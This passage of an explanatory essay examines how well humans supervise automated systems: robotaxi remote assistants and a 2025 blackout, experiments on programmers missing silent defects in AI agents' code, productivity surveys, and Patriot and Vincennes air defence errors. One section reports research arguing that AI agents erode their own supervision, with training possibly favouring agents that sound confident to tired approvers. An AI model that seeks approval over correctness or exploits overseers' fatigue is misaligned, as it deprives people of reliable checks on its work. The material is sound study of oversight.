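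If all 3,000 cars were on the road and the assistants were busy 70 percent of the time, each car could receive just under a minute of human attention per hour. Nobody outside the industry can check whether real demand is near that level. Seven American companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The number of cars one assistant can supervise would also depend on the kind of help the cars need. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, and someone driving one car can hardly assist another.

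Regulators may require a much stricter ratio. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles before relaxing the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. A rule can reflect caution or concern about taxi drivers' jobs as well as what the vehicles need, so the two ratios do not show that one company's cars are fourteen times as capable as another's.

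A fleet also needs workers besides remote assistants to clean and repair the cars, help passengers and retrieve stuck vehicles. Salvador reports on a 2024 study, based partly on interviews with 27 experts, whose models suggested that robotaxis would need 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline workers than ordinary taxis. These projections depend on assumed staffing ratios.

The basic US regulations for small commercial drones, which took effect in 2016, prohibit a remote pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. Delivery companies have relied on individual approvals to exceed that limit, so the number of drones allowed per pilot has varied with the company and its aircraft. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, under which one person could oversee several highly automated aircraft.

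### Machines that can wait and machines that cannot

One person can supervise many more robotaxis than missiles because a robotaxi can usually stop. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't get timely help. The passenger may be late, but the assistant can still solve the problem five minutes later. A missile keeps flying and using fuel, so if the operator takes too long, it may no longer be able to reach the new target. A delivery drone falls between the two, since it may be able to hover, land or turn back, but only while its battery lasts.

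If machines can wait for an operator, a company can plan mainly for average demand and accept some queues, but otherwise it has to plan for the busiest minute. If two missiles need a decision within the same minute and each decision takes a minute, one will be late, even if the operator had nothing to do for the previous hour. The operator can avoid this only by spreading the decisions out in advance, which is impossible when targets appear unexpectedly.

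Stopping can cause harm, though, particularly when many vehicles stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

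More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The company also became slow to answer its emergency hotline.

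The requests overwhelmed the assistants because a common cause made them arrive together. Suppose one assistant supports 43 cars that each need one minute of help per hour. The assistant is busy 72 percent of the time, and if the requests are spread out, most cars get an answer fairly soon. If all 43 cars request help at once, the last one waits 42 minutes. Sharing a large pool of assistants helps with ordinary fluctuations in demand, since somebody is nearly always free. But even 70 assistants would need more than 20 minutes to answer 1,500 simultaneous requests at a minute each. In a blackout, a car that got through one junction could also soon reach another dark signal and need help again.

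Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. The fan-out formula does not account for this because it assumes that the machines operate independently. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the problem was operational management. Software and management are not fully separate here, because the software determined how often the cars requested confirmation.

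### Does greater autonomy remove the limit?

The formula partly supports the idea that the limit is temporary, since better machines need help less often. If better software raises the warehouse robots' neglect time from 60 to 600 seconds and each interaction still takes 15 seconds, the fan-out rises from 5 to 41. Waymo's ratio, which is well above any in the experiments, suggests that such gains are possible outside the laboratory.

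But the interaction time may rise, because automation tends to leave the operator with the harder problems, as Bainbridge argued. If the remaining problems take 60 seconds each, the fan-out is 11 rather than 41. If the robots also wait an average of 60 seconds because their requests arrive together, the fan-out falls to 6. That is double the 3 for the original robots with waiting, but a much smaller gain than one might expect from a tenfold improvement in autonomy.

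Someone who answers rare requests also starts each one without the working picture that Bainbridge described. Markey's office cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American traffic law contributed, but the cause is not established. The case shows that a good fan-out figure does not guarantee good help, because the formula includes how long an answer takes but not whether it is right.

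An assistant who only answers requests also can't correct a mistake that the software has not detected. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets, and that Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke. Hiring more assistants would shorten the queue of requests, but it wouldn't help in such cases unless some of them watched the cars continuously, which would greatly reduce the number of cars each could supervise.

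After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had introduced a triage system to deal with the most important problems first. These changes should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout and the harm from those that have to wait. They are less useful against an unforeseen shared failure. Cars that run the same software can all develop the same fault at once, even if each one rarely needs help on an ordinary day. In Wuhan, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road.

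## Checking the work of AI systems in offices and programming

A robotaxi that needs help usually stops and signals for it, but an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input, may deliver a finished program or report that contains a mistake without any warning. The person who requested the work has to check it to find the mistake.

### Reviewing finished work

People who write a program know what each part is for and which cases they were unsure about. Someone reviewing an AI's program has only the result, and has to work out what the program should do, how the AI tried to do it and what it assumed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a task in which an AI agent had written code to add up each member's charges. The code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, but it ran without errors and gave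 the right total for every member who had never had a refund. To find the mistake, a reviewer had to read the code with the refund rule in mind, or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero.

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, point out that typos and awkward sentences in human work prompt a reader to slow down and look for other problems. AI output contains few such warning signs, because good and bad output look equally polished. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where AI-written code often follows the rules of the programming language but does the wrong thing.

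Many people check such code only by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53 percent of the scientists said they had checked code from AI tools by running it and 19 percent by reading it, though they could mention several methods. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but the billing code did not crash.

Automatic tests can catch more errors, but someone has to check that they test the right things. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests therefore often shift the reviewer's work without reducing it. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may also build the same misunderstanding into both.

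Other people read everything the AI produces, which is slow. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had made the job harder: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". When the result is wrong, the engineer has to write a new instruction and review the next attempt. Each round adds another change of context and more small decisions, according to *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026).

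### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. The users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little depended on the result and when the AI had already been right several times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only after something went wrong. In one case, the AI had cited an article that did not exist. One user said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the person only answered "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

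The researchers then watched 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function directly into the participant's file. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a visible defect that made automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, like the missing refunds, and passed the checks.

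Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand in a task, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done and then completed the other three.

Participants readily dealt with the visible defects, as expected, since they could not continue until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 percent). Nine of 12 people fixed the billing mistake, which was the easiest, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The 39 percent figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

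Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got towards finding the defect:

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this sequence. Almost everyone made some effort, but many made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Similarly, some of the volunteers with the spacecraft's diagnostic aid had opened the readings that contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

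The share of silent defects that programmers fixed also rose with skill, from 17 percent among beginners to 39 percent among intermediate programmers and 57 percent among advanced programmers, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. An agent lets beginners produce programs they lack the skill to write, and they may also lack the skill to judge them.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

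In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that their solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident on average, so the programmers' confidence was almost useless for judging whether their code worked.

Seeing their results halfway through improved participants' checking more than it improved their judgement of how well they had checked. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

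People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect could make someone feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but the longer time includes the repair.

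Participants wore eye-tracking glasses because the researchers hoped that gaze might reveal poor checking as it happened. Across the whole group, participants' eyes came to rest less often during tasks where they fixed the defect (147 times a minute) than during tasks where they missed it (167 times a minute). The difference went the other way among the 16 people who had one success and one miss, so the pattern in the whole group probably reflects differences between people. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish good checking from bad either.

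Typing was a clearer sign of whether participants fixed the defect. They spent 62 percent of the time without typing when they fixed it and 43 percent when they missed it. Someone who looks idle may be working out what should happen to a refund. Rerunning the same example looks busier, and people can feel vigilant because they have run tests and asked questions, even if none of these could have exposed the mistake.

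A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits the complacency experiments, in which people checked less when a machine worked consistently.

Programmers at work could catch more or fewer of an agent's errors than the participants in this experiment did. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than programmers whose agent seldom fails. But nothing serious depended on the result, and one participant said they would have checked a high-stakes task more carefully. Professional teams may also have a colleague review the code before they use it.

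### The hidden cost of an assistant

Using an AI system can take up mental capacity without people noticing. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested this with 20 computer science students who read short Java programs, half of them with a chatbot's help, and then answered questions about the programs without it. As a second task to measure spare capacity, the students pressed a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which happened every few seconds.

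The students responded 11 percent more slowly when they had the chatbot, even after the researchers excluded the moments when students were typing. Yet they reported the same workload on the NASA questionnaire with or without it. Their reactions were still about 7 percent slower during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available, possibly because some of them had skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanation instead and had to work out the program later.

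The chatbot did not measurably improve the students' understanding, but they scored close to full marks without it, so it could have raised their scores only slightly. The programs were only 30 to 70 lines long. As with Kirlik's autopilot, using help on a short job may take more work than it saves, and the result could be different for a program of 10,000 lines. The experiment does show that a questionnaire can miss some of the effort of working with AI.

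### Whether programmers finish sooner

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025 to test whether AI saved experienced programmers time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

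The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20 percent. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent about 9 percent of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4 percent waiting for that output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew much about their projects that the AI did not, so they were often faster than someone new to the code would have been.

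The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used much weaker AI models than those of late 2026. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models released only months later could do far more with less guidance. The gap between how fast people thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is more likely to last, because it concerns people's judgement of their own time.

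METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving. The intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

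METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the cases in which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long either task had taken. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have discouraged people from taking part.

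METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it easy to do tasks that were barely worth doing, such as building an elaborate display for data that few people will look at. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken estimates in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Programmers very probably save time with current AI, but neither the trials nor the survey gives a reliable figure for how much.

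### "Brain fry" and "botsitting"

Two large surveys asked about the same problem in office work generally. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside published the first, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, in March 2026. It covered 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI said they had at some time felt "brain fry", or mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

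Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* links heavy oversight of AI to 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Workers felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, but less productive with more than three. According to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026), workers with brain fry reported 33 percent more decision fatigue and more mistakes.

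AI also seemed to help some workers. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that people who used AI to spend less time on routine, repetitive work had lower burnout. The kind of work people give to AI, and how much checking it needs, may therefore matter more than how much they use it.

These results are self-reported and correlational. People with overwhelming jobs may turn to more AI tools, so the workload could cause both the tool use and the fatigue. Respondents also had to judge whether AI had caused their fatigue, which is hard to tell from one's own experience. BCG, the consultancy that led the survey, advises companies on using AI, so it has a commercial interest in a problem that better management could solve. Most of the AI users, 86 percent, said they had never had brain fry.

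In the second survey, Hinds and colleagues questioned 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on computers. On average, the workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week on what the researchers call "botsitting". This included 2.3 hours giving the AI information it needed, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours fixing problems.

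Subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours saved leaves 4.6, but workers may already have subtracted some of the botsitting when they estimated the 11. In *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, Newport reports Hinds's explanation that workers do not count all the time they spend waiting for agents and often ignore the time lost in switching between tools. Workers also spent 27 percent of their AI time, about 4.7 hours a week, learning the tools and building agents. Subtracting that as well would leave no time saved, though some of this work should save time later.

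Some botsitting is useful, since it includes checking important results. Workers who said that AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time on it, compared with 33 percent for the least successful users. Workers who skip it can save themselves time but create extra work for colleagues. In the same survey, 41 percent of workers said that they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and 77 percent had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month.

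These figures are also self-reported, and people are poor at estimating such times, as METR's first trial showed. Hinds and colleagues work with the research institute of Glean, which sells workplace AI. They recommend giving AI systems better access to a company's context, which fits what Glean sells. But a seller of AI has little obvious reason to exaggerate how much work AI creates, except to suggest that rival tools create more.

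### How many agents one person can review

Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of brain fry. Fan-out helps explain why. Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and the programmer needs 10 minutes to review the result. By the simple formula, the programmer can keep three agents busy (20/10 + 1). Now suppose a better agent works alone for two hours and writes six times as much code. If the programmer reviews it just as carefully, the review takes an hour, and the fan-out is still three.

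This differs from the warehouse robots, where longer work does not necessarily leave the operator more to inspect. The programmer could raise the fan-out to 13 by spending only 10 minutes on each two-hour result, but each line would get a sixth of the attention. Longer independent work lets one person run more agents only if they can safely check less of the work or check it faster.

Waiting for agents is also awkward because the length of the wait is unpredictable. One user told CBS News (*Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*) that one task might take AI five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes, so he was constantly changing gears. During a 50-second wait, a person can start something else but can't finish much of it.

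The explanations that AI systems give for their conclusions can add to what a reviewer has to read. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes AI systems for network security that write out step-by-step reasons for each warning, faster than anyone can read them. The paper proposes a design but does not test it. An explanation can save the reviewer from rebuilding the reasoning, but the reviewer still has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

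### Whether AI agents weaken their own supervision

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make people worse at supervising them. They begin with the workload of users, who have to approve the agent's actions, judge its plan and foresee what might go wrong while trying to get a job done. Agents often stop to ask for permission, and people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. Between requests, the agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions in a form that suits the software better than the reader.

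The second part of the argument, which applies Bainbridge's irony to agents, is that over months or years users lose the skill and judgement they need to spot the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that sound confident.

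Mitchell and colleagues dispute the suggestion that people might adapt to agents as they learned not to trust everything a search engine found. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their reply is fair for agents that can delete files or spend money, but less so for those that only write drafts.

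The first part of the argument has better support than the second. Dissanayake and colleagues saw people confidently approve faulty work within a single session. Long-term decline is harder to establish, and the drop among the Polish endoscopists may have had other causes. If using agents made people worse at checking them, experienced users should have missed more of the silent defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success. Participants also improved after seeing their own results. Thirty-six people are too few to rule out a gradual loss of skill, but the result does not suggest a rapid one. The proposed training loop is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no direct evidence that it has happened.

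A more serious objection is that agents save so much work that worse supervision may be acceptable. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI finished the early stages of a task sooner and even had more time left to verify and debug the result. Of the 16 who had the AI write the code, 11 spent that stage examining it by hand. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, participants consistently said that AI had reduced the effort of routine coding, even as their role shifted from writing code to supervising it.

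Whether using an AI agent is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed mistake does. Suppose an agent saves a programmer five hours a week after all the instructing and checking, and each undetected defect later takes 20 hours to fix. The programmer saves time overall if there is fewer than one such defect every four weeks. A mistake in an internal chart may waste ten minutes, so a quick look is enough. A mistake in software that bills customers could cancel a year's savings, so careful review is worthwhile even if it takes up most of the time the agent saves.

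Office reviewers also have an advantage over the pilots at Cali, because a program or a report can usually wait until they finish checking it. Much of the time pressure comes from deadlines and employers' expectations. According to Help Net Security, workers in the BCG survey who believed that their company expected more output because of AI were more fatigued. An employer who raises the target whenever AI saves an hour takes away time that people could have used to check the AI's work.

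## How combat changes the operator's task, shown by air defence crews

An air defence crew often has to act before it has finished checking what is on its screen. The crew may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, but if the object is one of their own aircraft, firing may kill everyone on board. These crews have worked with highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and several inquiries have examined cases in which they fired at the wrong target.

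### Civilian and combat conditions

Each condition in the table also occurs outside combat, but air defence crews are unusual because they can face all of them at once.

| Condition | Typical civilian work | Air defence in combat | Civilian work that comes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds in a car, minutes in a cockpit, days in an office | Seconds to a few minutes | Driving, resuscitation |
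| Chance to pause | Often good: a robotaxi can stop and a report can wait | Almost none once a missile is on its way | Flying, surgery |
| Deception and jamming | Rare, since most faults are accidents | The enemy hides, imitates harmless aircraft and blocks signals | Network security, fraud detection |
| Identity of the target or problem | Usually known | Often uncertain | Emergency medicine, policing |
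| Feedback | Frequent | Few real shots, and the crew may not learn what it hit | Nuclear control rooms |
| Fatigue | Rules often limit working hours | Long watches and broken sleep, sometimes for weeks | Hospital night shifts |
| Cost of acting and of waiting | Stopping is usually the safer choice | Either can kill | Emergency medicine, policing |

Combat sometimes leaves more time to react than civilian work does. Most air defence crews get longer than a driver, who may have only a second when a car pulls out. But the driver can brake, which is nearly always a good first response, whatever is in the road. A crew watching an unknown aircraft approach has no response that is right whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile.

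An enemy also makes evidence less trustworthy. An attacker can jam a radar just before striking, whereas ice blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 by chance. Crews try to recognise their own side with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a coded radio signal and identifies it as friendly if the reply is correct. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. A civilian reply is also weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian, because an enemy pilot can send one. The crew may therefore check everything available and still not know what is approaching.

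Crews get few chances to learn from experience, because an air defence operator may serve for years without firing at a real target. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with prompt feedback.

Fatigue makes the operator's task harder still. In 2005 Harris Lieberman and colleagues reported tests on 31 officers from an elite US Army unit, who slept about three hours during 53 hours of simulated combat. The officers' vigilance, memory and reasoning all declined severely. They were also hot, dehydrated and short of food, so the study does not show how much of the decline came from lack of sleep.

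Emergency medicine shares most of these conditions. Many stroke patients benefit more from a clot-dissolving drug the sooner they receive it, but the drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. The doctor may be exhausted and has to decide while the stroke progresses. However, a brain scan takes only minutes and usually distinguishes the two kinds of stroke, whereas an air defence crew may have no such test. Illnesses can be hard to recognise, but an enemy may also change its behaviour to mislead the crew.

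### How stress narrows attention

Danger can also change how people distribute their attention. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people under stress use fewer sources of information, first dropping the ones that don't matter for their task, which may help them, and then the ones that do.

In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested this by telling volunteers that a pressure chamber was taking them to the equivalent of 60 feet under water. The pressure never changed, but the volunteers' heart rates and anxiety rose. They missed more of the lights at the edge of their vision than a comparison group did, but they did equally well on a visual task straight ahead of them, so their performance on that task didn't reveal the problem.

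Stress can also lead people to decide before they have considered all their options. In 1987 Giora Keinan had about a hundred students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer that showed one possible answer at a time. He threatened some of them with electric shocks, though he never gave any. Those students more often chose an answer before they had looked at all the options, and they looked through the options less systematically.

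These results fit what Colombian investigators concluded about the captain at Cali, whose attention had narrowed to the flight computer. But in 2003 Eran Chajut and Daniel Algom found that people under stress were better at ignoring distracting words, as Easterbrook's theory would predict, so stress doesn't always make people worse at directing attention. Whether narrowing helps depends on whether the ignored information turns out to matter.

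Laboratory stress is also mild, because researchers cannot ethically make volunteers fear for their lives. A US Army experiment, described by Mitchell Berkun and colleagues in 1962, came closer by making soldiers on an aircraft believe that it was about to crash-land. They filled in complicated forms less well than soldiers on the ground, but this shows a general loss of performance rather than narrowed attention. And most of the evidence comes from people with little practice at the task, while military crews train partly to keep working under stress.

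After an accident, stress is hard to separate from other explanations. An operator who overlooked a reading may have been frightened, busy with something else or already convinced of the answer.

### Approval and veto

Air defence weapons can work at level 5 or level 6 of the ten-level automation scale. In approval mode (level 5), the weapon fires only if the operator consents, and in veto mode (level 6), it fires unless the operator stops it in time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both modes in the American Patriot missile system, where they are called semi-automatic and automatic. In either mode, the operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight.

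The difference matters most when the operator runs out of time. Whether the weapon should then fire depends on how likely the target is to be hostile, and on how much harm would result from wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire.

Suppose an unstopped missile kills four people on average, a friendly aircraft carries two, and the crew's weapon never misses. The crew has no time to check a target that the computer has labelled a missile. If five out of six such targets really are missiles, holding fire leads to an average of 3.3 deaths per target and shooting leads to 0.3, so veto mode is much better. If only one in twenty is a missile, holding fire leads to 0.2 deaths and shooting leads to 1.9. The two modes lead to the same average number of deaths when one target in three is a missile.

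Neither mode guarantees that anyone exercises judgement. If a crew approves whatever the computer recommends, the system fires automatically after a short delay. A veto is of little use if the operator has no information that could contradict the computer. Hawley concludes from 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

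Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed little human judgement, because it would have fired in a nuclear war and high above ordinary air traffic. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are aircraft as well as missiles. The Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and the apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it.

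During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, nine of which were ballistic missiles, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of these mistakes.

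Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming to destroy their own radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the aircraft did not answer the IFF signal, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew also lacked wider information about friendly aircraft in the area.

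Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley gives less than ten seconds and the British board about a minute, though they may have counted from different moments. The difference matters because a crew with a minute might have gained useful evidence by waiting. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

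The sources also leave it unclear whether a person approved the shot. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, write that Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored. Hawley's later account of what changed after the Tornado was lost implies that the battery that shot it down was also in automatic mode. But the British board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone gave the order.

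**The F/A-18.** After the first shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire. Some days later, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

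There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the target's expected position, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it. Hawley's 2007 report says the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile, but his later account describes a false track that led the interceptor to a nearby aircraft. Neither account says how many seconds the crew had.

Returning the launchers from standby to ready looked like a preparatory step but worked as consent to fire, so the standby arrangement was neither approval nor veto. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Closer attention to the radar screen would not have prevented this error, which is the same kind pilots make when they lose track of an autopilot's mode.

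### Why the Patriot crews trusted the computer

Hawley says that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not include this information. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

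A classification system can be right almost every time and still have many of its warnings turn out false, as with alarms for rare faults. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the invasion while 60 Patriot units were in the field. With that many flights and radars, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and 9 missiles cross the radars, and the computer identifies every missile correctly but mistakes one aircraft in 5,000 for a missile. It will report 11 missiles, two of which will be friendly aircraft.

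The Army's inquiries therefore support putting part of the blame on automation. Hawley's team named two main causes. Designers had automated functions without considering what this left for the crew to do, and the crews relied on the computer too much. The team traced much of this overreliance to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. It did not conclude that the crews had too much to do. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He was describing underload followed by an immediate need to rebuild situation awareness.

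Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. Some of the evidence is still classified. But the Army's own board criticised the same training and what it called "blind faith in technology", and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

The board of inquiry also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying the available evidence should have led him to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The evidence might have been enough for someone with time to study it, but the director had to recognise its importance while the missile was in flight.

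### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but was impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule caused no deaths. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

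*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), another article by Hawley, describes a better solution than standby. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires the operator's explicit consent before Patriot fires at a target. It does what commanders had wanted standby to do, but nobody can give consent by accident while preparing the launchers.

The Army also changed the software and tried out a larger command post, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to make these decisions. New training included situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Mistaken shootdowns still happened in a 2006 test of the new software. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Crews had not been given enough practice at working out when the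 computer was wrong.

### USS Vincennes

Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed incorrect information from their computer, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct information from theirs. In the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, they shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and combined the tracks with other information on its displays, but the crew had to decide what each aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. His assessment is included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

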